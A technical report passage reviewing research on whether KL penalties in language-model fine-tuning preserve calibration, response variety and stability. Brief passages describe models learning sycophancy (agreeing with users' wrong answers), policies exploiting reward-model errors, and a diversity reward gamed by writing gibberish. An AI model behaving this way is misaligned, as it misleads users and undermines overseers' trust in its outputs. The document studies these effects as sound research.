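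Something like this happened to InstructGPT's SFT model, whose loss on held-out examples was lowest after one pass through the training data. The team trained it for 16 passes because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. A developer who selects a model by how much people like its responses can therefore make the model overconfident without noticing.

The usual KL penalty can't prevent overconfidence that arises during SFT, because it applies only afterwards. It may even preserve the problem, since it penalises divergence from the overconfident SFT model. A penalty during SFT could help. Riemer and colleagues added one to reduce forgetting, but they didn't test its effect on calibration.

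### Why reward models favour confident wording

When models are trained on human preferences, the reward can be biased towards confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked four models to answer common-sense questions and state their confidence from 0 to 10. The two models with only supervised training gave a range of ratings, while their counterparts trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones.

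To find out why, they took pairs of responses from a benchmark for reward models and added a random confidence score to each response. In one test, they compared two copies of the same response, one with a score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the response was good or bad.

A policy trained on such a reward can raise its score by sounding surer. Suppose stating high confidence adds 0.2 to the reward, and the reference model states high and low confidence equally often. With β = 0.1, the best policy states high confidence about 7 times as often as low confidence, and with β = 0.02, about 22,000 times as often. A KL penalty can therefore limit the effect of this bias, as it limits other reward-model errors, but only if β is large enough and the training responses contain statements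 of confidence.

Leng and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that ordinary PPO made calibration worse than SFT did. For Llama3-8B, ECE was lower after PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons, and for Mistral-7B most differences were small.

Part of the explanation is that ECE also depends on accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B's accuracy with written reasoning rose from 55% to 74% after PPO, while its ECE fell from 44% to 26%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence rose only from about 98.5% to 99.6%, much less than its accuracy, so the gap between the two shrank.

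The bias had a clearer effect when the team changed a quarter of the single-turn training prompts to also ask for the model's confidence, keeping the same reward model. On common-sense questions with written reasoning, Llama3-8B's ECE was 26.5% after this training, compared with 17.7% after ordinary PPO and 19.3% after SFT.

They also retrained the reward model to reward high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. When Llama3-8B answered common-sense questions directly, this reduced ECE from 22.2% to 12.1%, with the same prompts and almost the same accuracy. Only the reward model differed, so this is good evidence that the original reward model's bias caused much of the overconfidence.

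### Can rewarding agreement distort confidence?

Human raters may also reward a model for sycophancy, which means agreeing with them even when they are wrong. If a model learns to endorse false claims, its confidence might no longer indicate whether a claim is true.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this idea on Qwen3-8B, using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1. The prompts contained a wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. It could earn up to 0.5 more for words that express certainty.

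On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, ECE was 9.7% for the original model, 9.9% after ordinary SFT and 10.3% after the sycophancy training. If the sycophancy training had no effect, a difference from the original model of at least 0.6 points would occur by chance about 38% of the time. The title's "calibration collapse" is therefore misleading, and Sahoo acknowledges that the effect wasn't statistically significant.

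The experiment also couldn't separate agreement from confident wording, since the reward encouraged both. Sahoo suggests that the KL penalty may have been too weak to preserve calibration fully, but there was no run without a penalty for comparison. The effect may also have been small because of the model's resistance to the training. Before training, it corrected the wrong answer in two of three sampled prompts.

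In principle, a KL penalty could restrain sycophancy, because the policy has to move away from the reference model to agree with users more often. It would not help if the reference model was already sycophantic.

### How well calibrated are recent models?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers have largely stopped publishing calibration results, so outside researchers have to measure calibration themselves. Luo and colleagues tested fine-tuned open models released in 2024 and 2025, and found large calibration errors in their answer probabilities. They also asked the models to state their confidence. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for both measures, averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU.

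| Model | ECE of answer probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23.7% | 25.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 16.2% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 12.9% | 11.2% |

Stated confidence was about as good as answer probabilities for three of the models and much worse for Yi. GPT-4o had an expected calibration error of 21.2% for its answer probabilities on the medical questions, so poor calibration isn't limited to small open models.

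The MMLU figures probably overstate the calibration errors somewhat. Luo and colleagues calculated ECE separately for each subject, which leaves few answers in each bin, so random variation raises the measured ECE. It was still 8% to 10% after they fitted a temperature for each subject using labelled answers. Sahoo pooled questions from five subjects and measured an ECE of only 9.7% for Qwen3-8B.

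Adjusting the temperature can still remove much of the overconfidence in these models, as it did for Kadavath and colleagues. Luo and colleagues wanted to choose the temperature using the pretrained model instead of labelled answers. They first picked the temperature that brought the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities closest to the pretrained model's, measured by forward KL. This made the fine-tuned models underconfident.

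The reason was that fine-tuning had changed some of the answers, usually for the better. Suppose the pretrained model gives A 50% and B 30%, and the fine-tuned model has learned enough to choose B. The pretrained model's 30% then underestimates the chance that B is right. Luo and colleagues therefore used only the questions that both models answered the same way. This reduced Gemma's ECE from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly lower than the 9.7% they achieved with labelled answers. Using pretrained Gemma's confidence to calibrate GPT-4o reduced its ECE on the medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

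This result shows a limit of protecting calibration by keeping a fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one. The pretrained model's probabilities may match its accuracy, but if fine-tuning makes the model more accurate, a penalty that kept those probabilities unchanged would leave it underconfident.

Stated confidence can also be too low. The data company Scale AI asked several OpenAI reasoning models to solve GSM8K problems and state their confidence from 0% to 100%. o3 answered about 97% of the problems correctly but stated an average confidence of about 90%, while o3-mini and o1 stated about 100%. Stated confidence also depends on the prompt. With an earlier version of the prompt, o3 sometimes gave a confidence below 50%, and its calibration error was 24%. Asking it to explain its confidence reduced the error to 9% without changing its accuracy, although o3 did not give the explanation.

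Whether a model guesses or declines to answer when it is unsure is separate from how well calibrated its probabilities are. OpenAI tested InstructGPT models' willingness to guess using TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. One version of the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain.

With this prompt, 43% of the answers from the largest GPT-3 model were false, compared with 12% from the largest PPO model. The share of answers that were true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment", rose from 34% to 50%, and the share that were both true and informative rose from 23% to 38%. Fine-tuning made the model less likely to give false answers, even though it made the model more certain on the bias tests.

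OpenAI's team also noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much on simple questions. They suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", and the reward model had learned to favour hedging. The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested favoured confident answers instead. Human feedback can push a model towards caution or confidence, depending on what the raters reward, and a KL penalty resists both changes equally.

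## Does a KL penalty keep a model calibrated?

A KL penalty can keep a model's calibration error close to its original level. In the main experiment on this question, the same training without the penalty doubled the error. But the penalty also halved the model's gain in mathematics, and it seems to have helped calibration largely by protecting factual accuracy, not by lowering confidence. Four studies that changed β reached different conclusions about whether a stronger penalty also makes responses more varied.

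### Training with and without the penalty

Li and colleagues trained the pretrained models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. They used GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They ran each algorithm without a KL penalty and with a reverse KL penalty of β = 0.04 towards the pretrained model. They then tested the models on new competition problems from the MATH dataset, allowing four attempts at each, and on TruthfulQA.

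The team measured calibration only on TruthfulQA, in a multiple-choice version where the model answered with only a letter. They measured its confidence as the share of ten samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.7, that gave the most common answer. This overstates confidence when a model is unsure. If a model gives each of two options a 50% probability, the more common answer makes up 62% of ten samples on average, so a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident by 12 points. Part of the base model's ECE of 10.2% may therefore come from the method.

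The table shows the results for the 3B model with GRPO. In some runs, the team updated the model only on its correct responses or only on its wrong ones.

| Responses used for updates | KL penalty | MATH | TruthfulQA | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | – | 41% | 48.9% | 10.2% |
| Correct and wrong | no | 61% | 35.0% | 21.0% |
| Correct and wrong | yes | 51% | 48.0% | 12.5% |
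| Correct only | no | 50% | 37.9% | 19.0% |
| Correct only | yes | 45% | 47.0% | 14.2% |
| Wrong only | no | 29% | 31.0% | 24.2% |
| Wrong only | yes | 40% | 42.0% | 17.1% |

With ordinary GRPO, the penalty kept ECE within about 2 points of the base model's and TruthfulQA accuracy within 1 point, but MATH accuracy rose by 10 points instead of 20. The pattern was the same for DAPO and GSPO, where ECE was about 13% with the penalty, compared with 24% and 26% without it. The 7B model started with an ECE of 8.9%, which GRPO raised to 14.5% without the penalty and 9.5% with it.

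The penalty also preserved the models' tendency to decline questions that have no known answer. The 3B model declined 37% of them before training, 25% after GRPO without the penalty and 35% after GRPO with it.

These effects are large, but the evidence comes from only two small models from one family, one training dataset and one calibration benchmark. The published tables have no error bars. They also include only one non-zero β, so they can't show how calibration changes with the strength of the ordinary penalty.

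### Lost accuracy or added confidence?

ECE can rise because a model becomes more confident or because it becomes less accurate. The published figures point to lost accuracy. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than the ECE. After GRPO without the penalty, accuracy on TruthfulQA was 35% and ECE was 21%, so average confidence was at most about 56%, compared with a limit of 59% for the base model. These limits are approximate because the accuracy figures come from one answer per question and the ECE from the majority answer among ten.

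The unpenalised model may therefore have been no more confident than the base model. It was wrong more often, but its confidence did not fall as much as its accuracy. In that case, the penalty protected calibration mainly by preventing forgetting. The 7B figures also fit this explanation, since the limit on average confidence fell from 65% before training to 56% after unpenalised GRPO.

Li and colleagues give a different explanation, based on token entropy, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Token entropy fell almost to zero during training without the penalty, but levelled off much higher with it. This is good evidence that the penalty limited sharpening on the training problems. But the collapse in entropy can't have carried over fully to TruthfulQA, because a model that was nearly certain of every token would have given the same letter in almost all ten samples, and average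 confidence was 56% or less.

### Learning only from successes or only from failures

The runs trained on only correct or only wrong responses suggest that training can damage calibration in two ways. GRPO applies the same signal to every token in a response, so when a response reaches the right answer through a faulty step, training reinforces that step too. Training also reinforces common responses the most, so probability concentrates on a few of them. Li and colleagues found that the model trained only on correct responses was overconfident on TruthfulQA.

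Training on failures lowers the probability of every token in a wrong response, including the many that belong to correct steps or ordinary grammar. The lost probability spreads to tokens that the base model rarely produced. The model became less accurate on both tests, and even its right answers often had low confidence.

This model was almost certainly overconfident on some questions too, because underconfidence alone can't explain its ECE of 24.2%. If its confidence had been too low in every bin, its average confidence would have been about 31 − 24 = 7%. But its confidence was the share of the most common of ten answers, which is always at least 10%.

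The penalty lowered ECE in both cases because it resists any move away from the base model's probabilities, whether up or down. An entropy bonus would probably have made the underconfidence worse. In the failure-only runs, the penalty also raised MATH accuracy from 29% to 40% by preventing most of the damage.

### A penalty with a ceiling

Li and colleagues argue that reverse KL blocks useful new reasoning, because it so heavily penalises tokens that the reference rarely gives. Their method, CARE-RFT, replaces reverse KL with a skew KL:

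$$D_\alpha=\sum_{v}\pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\alpha\,\pi(v)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over the possible next tokens $v$. Skew KL compares the policy with a mixture of policy and reference, where α is the policy's share. At α = 0 it equals reverse KL. The mixture always contains at least α times the policy's own probability, so skew KL can't exceed log(1/α). The team chose α = 0.8, which makes this limit 0.22 nats. If the policy always picks a token that the reference picks one time in a thousand, reverse KL is 6.9 nats and skew KL is 0.22.

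With skew KL and the same β of 0.04, the 3B model scored 60% on MATH, almost as much as without a penalty, and its ECE was 13.2%. The 7B model scored 70% on MATH, compared with 72% without a penalty, and its ECE was 8.6%, slightly below the base model's.

Part of the gain in mathematics may come from a weaker penalty. For small departures from the reference, skew KL is about $(1-\alpha)^2$ times reverse KL, or 4% of it at α = 0.8. The table lists this factor alongside the 3B results.

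| Penalty | Strength for small departures | MATH | TruthfulQA | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (α = 0) | 1 | 51.0% | 48.0% | 12.5% |
| Skew KL, α = 0.4 | 0.36 | 56.2% | 47.2% | 12.8% |
| Skew KL, α = 0.8 | 0.04 | 60.0% | 46.5% | 13.2% |
| Skew KL, α = 0.9 | 0.01 | 59.2% | 45.8% | 13.8% |
| None | 0 | 61.0% | 35.0% | 21.0% |

ECE rose by little more than 1 point as this strength fell a hundredfold, then jumped when there was no penalty. A very weak penalty may therefore be enough to protect calibration in this setting. The team did not compare skew KL with a reverse KL penalty of β = 0.0016, which is equally strong near the reference. That comparison could show whether the ceiling matters.

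The skew KL penalty stays small even when the policy drops a token, although Li and colleagues also describe it as strict about lowering a token's probability. One factor in its gradient grows without limit as the policy drops the token, but that factor is multiplied by the policy's own probability for the token. If the policy drops one of two equally likely answers, skew KL is 0.11 nats, compared with 0.69 for reverse KL. In the 60/40 example with β = 0.1, the best policy gives answer A a probability of 99.5% under skew KL and 92% under reverse KL. The skew KL objective therefore doesn't guarantee the good calibration seen in these experiments.

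### Does the penalty stop sharpening or slow it?

In theory, a small KL penalty slows the growth of confidence without stopping it. The entropy in the penalised runs levelled off, but this is compatible with the theory because the 3B model was probably still far from the best policy after 700 training steps. With rewards of 1 and −1 and β = 0.04, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{50}$, so it would almost never fail a training problem that the reference could sometimes solve. The penalised 3B model still failed about half of the MATH test problems in four attempts. The runs show that the penalty slowed the change, but not where the change would have ended.

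Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with five standard methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. As training continued, accuracy on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition eventually dropped abruptly with all five. They attribute the drop to a loss of alternative strategies for solving problems.

They also prove that a KL penalty can't keep several strategies in use if the average reward for one is high enough above the rest, which agrees with the analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues. Suppose the reference uses four strategies equally often and β is 0.04. The best policy uses one of them more than 99% of the time once its average reward is about 0.23 higher than that of each of the other three.

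Their remedy prompts the model with several named strategies for each problem, then penalises any strategy that gains probability faster than the others, relative to the original model. Qwen3-4B solved 56.7% of the competition problems with this method and 43.3% with GRPO, whether or not GRPO had a KL penalty. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about four. The team measured accuracy and how concentrated the strategies were, so the collapse is only indirect evidence about calibration.

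### Does a larger β make responses more varied?

Calibration scores don't capture variety, so researchers usually measure it by sampling several responses to one prompt and comparing them.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that models handled unfamiliar prompts better after RLHF than after SFT alone, but gave much less varied responses to any one prompt. When they increased the KL coefficient β, performance fell, as expected, but so did the variety of responses to each prompt.

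*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the opposite result. Its method samples a batch of responses, such as 16, and fine-tunes the model on the one that a reward model scores highest, with a KL penalty in the loss. It then repeats the process with the updated model. Without the penalty, LLaMA-7B earned the highest reward but collapsed to very similar responses. With a penalty coefficient of 0.35, its responses stayed almost as varied as before training, and the reward was only slightly lower.

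In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025), raising the KL penalty β from 0.05 to 0.075 for Gemma-2B made responses more varied but lowered reward-model scores. Adding a novelty bonus increased variety at either β without lowering the scores. A small network predicts the internal state that will follow each token, and the policy earns the bonus where the prediction is poor, unless the token was the policy's most likely choice. In Reddit summaries, 40% of word sequences were distinct after SFT, 21% after ordinary RLHF and 28% with the bonus.

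Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to write prompts that provoke toxic responses from another model (*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, 2024). A larger KL penalty weight, β, made the prompts more varied but much less effective, and no value made them both varied and effective.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they used different kinds of KL penalty. For SuperHF, Mukobi and colleagues used forward KL, which protects the reference model's less common responses much more strongly than the reverse KL used in the other studies. The SuperHF result is therefore not good evidence about reverse KL, the usual penalty.

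The studies also used different reward models and compared different ranges of β. The most striking SuperHF result comes from comparing no penalty with a strong one, whereas Sun and colleagues compared two moderate values. A penalty could prevent a complete collapse and still be an inefficient way to gain more variety beyond that.

The quality of the reference model also matters. GPT-2 is not good at provoking toxic responses, so a policy that stays close to it can't be very effective at doing so. *SuperHF* reports that starting from an instruction-tuned model instead of the pretrained one widened the range of coefficients that gave both high reward and varied responses. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It shows that the penalty stops the probability of valid alternatives from becoming arbitrarily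 small, but also lowers training accuracy. This helps if the base model is capable, but can hold back learning if it is weak.

Different measures of variety can give conflicting results for the same model. When Sun and colleagues trained Gemma-7B to follow instructions with ordinary RLHF, the share of distinct word sequences rose from 21% to 23%, suggesting more variety, but the average similarity in meaning between responses also rose, from 0.64 to 0.73. The share of distinct sequences depends on response length, and a version corrected for length fell slightly. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that SFT and reward-based training affect the spread of next-token predictions differently from the variety of whole responses.

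The result from Kirk and colleagues remains the hardest to explain. As β grows, the best policy approaches the SFT model, which gave more varied responses than the RLHF model, so a larger β should have increased variety. It may not have done so because training didn't come close to the best policy, but their result doesn't establish the cause.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also train calibration directly, by asking the model to state its confidence and rewarding it when the number is accurate. One such method, RLCR, subtracts a Brier score from the reward for a correct answer:

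$$R=r-(c-r)^2$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average Brier score is 0.21 when it states 0.7 and 0.25 when it states 0.9. A lower score means a smaller deduction, so stating confidence accurately leads to a higher reward.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, compared RLCR with ordinary GRPO and with their own method, DCPO. They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

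| Method | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 37.2% |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 13.9% |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 12.8% |

GRPO lowered ECE because it made the model more accurate, but it also made stated confidence less informative. The chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 61% to 53%, where 50% is no better than guessing.

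How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on the comparison. GRPO scored 60.4% when the prompt did not ask for a confidence, about 4 points more than RLCR, but only 1 point more when it did. Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If an overconfident model is more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones, making right responses more likely also raises its average confidence, but calibration requires lowering it. Their proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. In practice, higher accuracy also closes part of the gap between confidence and accuracy, as GRPO's lower ECE shows.

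DCPO avoids the conflict by training the two parts of a response separately. The model first writes its reasoning and answer, then states its confidence. The reward for a correct answer changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens. A second reward changes only those of the confidence tokens, and it is higher the closer the stated confidence is to a target:

$$R_c=-\,|c-t|,\qquad t=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar r+\tfrac{1}{2}\,r$$

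The model writes eight responses to each problem, and $\bar r$ is the share that are correct. If six of the eight are correct, $t$ is 0.875 for a correct response and 0.375 for a wrong one.

Each half of the target makes up for a weakness in the other. With $r$ alone, a model that is right 75% of the time would do best by stating 100% confidence, because the reward uses absolute rather than squared error. With $\bar r$ alone, right and wrong responses to a problem have the same target, so the model can't learn to tell them apart. ECE was 12.8% with the mixed target, 13.8% with $r$ alone and 20.9% with $\bar r$ alone. When the team stopped training the two parts separately, ECE rose to 25.8% and accuracy fell to 57.3%.

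DCPO also worked on programming problems. Average accuracy was about the same as with GRPO, at 51%, while ECE was 17.5% instead of 28.7%.

These experiments don't show whether training confidence directly works better than a KL penalty, because Ma and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero and Li and colleagues did not train stated confidence. Their ECE figures aren't comparable either, since one team measured stated confidence on mathematics problems and the other measured agreement between samples on TruthfulQA. A developer could also combine the two approaches by applying a KL penalty to the reasoning tokens and a calibration reward to the confidence tokens.

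### When the reference is already overconfident

The reference model in the CARE-RFT experiments was a good target for the KL penalty because it was a pretrained model with an ECE of about 10%. If the reference is instead an overconfident SFT model, the penalty helps to preserve its overconfidence.

*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) shows how narrow an SFT model can become. The model's token entropy was 0.184 after moderate SFT but only 0.024 after excessive SFT, when the training loss was close to zero. The overtrained model was slightly more accurate on a single attempt at a mathematics test, 15.8% against 15.2%, so a developer who chose by single-attempt accuracy would pick it. But allowing more attempts raised its score by only 11 points, compared with 15 for the moderately trained model.

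Suppose the reference model assigns 99% probability to answer A on questions where A is right 60% of the time. A policy that corrected this to 60% would have a reverse KL of about 1.2 nats, so the penalty discourages the correction. Always giving A also maximises the expected reward for correct answers, so neither part of the objective favours calibration.

However, SFT doesn't always produce a poor reference. Mukobi and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU as the mean squared gap between the models' answer probabilities and the share of answers that were right. This error was 0.0212 for pretrained LLaMA-7B and 0.0081 for the instruction-tuned version. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, RLHF raised the error to 0.0102, while SuperHF lowered it to 0.0050. They did not vary β in this test, so the results don't show how much the penalty contributed.

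Developers can measure the reference model's calibration before reinforcement learning starts. If the model is poorly calibrated, they can use an earlier SFT checkpoint as the reference or correct the model's temperature first.

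## How is the penalty used today, and why do some developers drop it?

Developers no longer agree on whether to use a KL penalty. Many set its coefficient, β, to zero when they train with verifiable rewards, and others keep a small penalty. Their reasons mostly concern accuracy, stability and memory. A few developers mention forgetting, but none of the reasons below concerns calibration. Experiments that use the penalty are also hard to compare, because training software estimates it in several ways, some of which give the wrong gradient.

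### Who keeps the penalty?

DeepSeek, the company that introduced GRPO, still had a KL term in its training objective at the end of 2025. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none at all can give better results in mathematics and some other areas.

Two values of β are common in research on reasoning. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 as the value for DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, and 0.04 as the original setting in TRL, a widely used training library. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (November 2026) still used β = 0.04, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

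In theory, both values are too small to limit the policy much. With rewards of 0 or 1, even β = 0.04 lets the best policy multiply the odds of a right answer by about 72 billion. In practice, such penalties mainly affect how quickly the policy changes and which path it takes.

Some developers of specialised models keep the penalty to protect general abilities. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) describes a chemistry model trained first with SFT and then with GRPO. Its developers added a KL penalty to prevent "language degradation", "format drift" and outputs that exploit the reward. The first two are forms of forgetting, and preventing the third was the penalty's original purpose.

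DeepSeek also discusses forgetting in its reports, but says that methods other than the KL penalty prevent it. For V3.2, the company combined reasoning, agent tasks and training on human preferences in a single reinforcement learning stage. It says this avoided the catastrophic forgetting that is common when developers train a model on one kind of task after another. The method resembles replay, since the model keeps training on every kind of task.

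The next model went further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, using SFT and then GRPO. It then replaced the combined reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which one final model learns from more than ten of these specialists. The final model writes the responses, and training minimises

$$\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{E_i})$$

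where $\pi_{E_i}$ is the specialist for area $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. On mathematics problems the final model should follow the mathematics specialist, and on programming tasks the programming specialist. According to the report, this largely avoids the losses that often occur when developers average weights or mix rewards.

This is a reverse KL with no reward, computed on prompts for the abilities the developer wants to keep. It therefore has the two features that made KL losses effective against forgetting in earlier experiments. But the specialists were trained with reinforcement learning, so the final model would presumably also copy any overconfidence they acquired.

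*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes the same sequence of SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. It attributes essentially all of the new model's gains to better training data and tasks, not to changes in the algorithms.

### The case for setting β to zero

The penalty was originally meant to limit the exploitation of reward-model errors. It is less necessary when a program checks the final answer, because this leaves much less to exploit, but only part of current training uses such checks. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek-V4's developers had the model itself grade responses against written criteria. A policy could learn to exploit any errors in these grades, so the original reason for a penalty still applies. This difference may partly explain why DeepSeek found that mathematics needed less of a penalty than other areas.

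Another argument for dropping the penalty is that it might limit reasoning by keeping the policy too close to the reference model. Lu and colleagues report that the developers of DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, three well-known variants of GRPO, all removed the KL term for this reason.

Long responses make this worse. Suppose training changes a model by an average of 0.01 nats per token. The KL is then 1 nat for a 100-token response, but 100 nats for a 10,000-token chain of reasoning. With β = 0.04, the penalty on the long response is 4 points, four times the reward for a right answer. With β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.1 points.

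The last reason is practical, since computing the penalty requires keeping the reference model available and running it on every sampled response. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, removed the penalty because the policy and the reference would not both fit in the memory of their two H100 processors. They did not claim that training works better without it. The fact that a model was trained without the penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty was harmful.

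### Accuracy against stability

Long GRPO runs often end in collapse, an abrupt drop in accuracy. Lu and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty could prevent this. They raised β from 0.001 to 0.04 and trained for longer on competition mathematics. The stronger penalty delayed the collapse, but accuracy was substantially lower than with their own method, which used no penalty.

That method, PrAg-PO, varies the instructions instead. Each problem is paired with one of at least 13 prompt templates for different styles of reasoning, and part of the reward depends on following the requested format. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, PrAg-PO averaged 45.2% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.6% for GRPO with β = 0.001. Dr. GRPO and DAPO collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while PrAg-PO kept improving the model for more than 2,000, though it can still collapse eventually.

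DAPO, which has no KL penalty, also beat GRPO on all three models that Lu and colleagues trained, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because DAPO also loosens the limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability.

In a cleaner comparison, *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and lower values gave higher accuracy. This result and the smaller gain in mathematics that Li's team saw in the CARE-RFT experiments are fairly consistent evidence that the penalty limits gains in reasoning training. But Lu's team tested only mathematics, so their results do not show what the unpenalised models may have forgotten.

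A penalty can also raise accuracy when training would otherwise collapse. In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on an arithmetic puzzle in which it receives three digits, chooses one as the target, and has to combine the other two to reach it. They measured accuracy on a single attempt and the chance that at least one of five attempts was right.

| β | One attempt | Five attempts |
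|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.3% | 66.5% |
| 0 | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| 0.05 | 90.8% | 94.0% |
| 0.10 | 91.1% | 92.7% |

Without the penalty, the model's entropy fell almost to zero, so five attempts were no better than one. The model scored higher with the penalty, both on one attempt and on five. The unpenalised model probably did worse because it settled on one kind of solution too early and stopped finding others. However, the model had only two layers and gave three-token answers, so it was much simpler than a modern language model.

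*UpSkill* used school mathematics problems in its larger experiments, and the main runs had no KL penalty. It also rewarded models for using recognisably different strategies, which a model can exploit by writing a different kind of gibberish for each one. When this reward was used alone, without checking answers, adding a KL penalty reduced Qwen 2.5-7B's gain over five attempts from 5.2 to 4.0 points but raised Llama 3.1-8B's from 0.8 to 2.4. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often ended up repeating one word endlessly, and the penalty reduced this considerably. These results fit the penalty's original purpose, since the new reward was easy to exploit.

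Old samples are another source of instability. In large training runs, one set of processors often generates responses while another updates the policy, so the policy learns from responses that an older version of itself wrote. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on number puzzles with long delays between generating responses and learning from them. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a penalty of only β = 0.005 stabilised it with a suitable implementation.

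*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models trained from scratch. When rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task, GRPO without a penalty collapsed, and its error rose during training. A penalty with β = 0.04 prevented this. This penalty measured distance from the version of the policy that had generated the latest samples, not from a fixed reference model. Such a penalty keeps the samples relevant but does not protect the original model's abilities in the long run.

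DeepSeek-V3.2's developers handled old samples another way. They compared the current policy with the version that generated each response, and left a response out of the update if its reward was below average and its tokens had become much less probable since it was generated. This check needs no reference model, so a developer who wants only stability may not need a KL penalty.

### How software estimates the KL

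Most training software estimates the KL from the tokens that the policy happened to sample. If $\rho$ is the reference's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's, the three common estimators are

$$K_1=-\log\rho,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad K_3=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

K1 is the plain log ratio described earlier in the report. John Schulman proposed K3 in a 2020 blog post as an alternative that is never negative, and GRPO uses K3.

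In the earlier example, the policy gives answer A 90% and answer B 10%, while the reference gives each 50%. The true reverse KL is 0.37 nats.

| Estimator | If the policy samples A | If it samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| K2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| K3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

K1 and K3 are both right on average, while K2 is too low. K3 also varies very little when the policy is close to the reference. If the policy gives A 55% and B 45%, the true KL is 0.005. K1 gives 0.095 for A and −0.105 for B, while K3 gives 0.004 and 0.006. K3 loses this advantage further from the reference, and in the 90/10 case it varies slightly more than K1.

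### Why some choices give the wrong gradient

An estimator of the KL penalty can be right on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction, because the gradient that training follows depends on where the software puts the estimate. The software can put it in the reward, where it is a fixed number that raises or lowers a sampled response's score, or in the loss, where the software differentiates the estimator's formula. Neither method captures the whole effect in general, because changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often the policy samples that response.

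For the 90/10 example, the table gives the average pull on the log odds of A when β = 1. A positive number means a pull back towards the reference, and the correct value is 0.20. The last column summarises what happened when Shah and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with each version.

| Estimator and placement | Pull towards the reference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.20 | Stable |
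| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | Stable |

Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. The estimate is 2.39 for B and 0.14 for A, so subtracting it from the reward penalises B more than A, even though the policy already gives B too rarely. In the experiments, training collapsed at least partly at every β the team tried.

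Putting K1 in the loss does not, on average, pull the model toward the reference model, because the reference model drops out of the gradient. Training should therefore behave as it would without a penalty, but with added noise. Llama trained stably with only one of the four values of β.

This problem may affect published models. The training loss in *CatalyticMLLM* contains the plain log ratio, averaged over the tokens of each response. If the software differentiated that formula as written, the reference model had no effect on the gradient, so the penalty could not have protected the model's language as intended.

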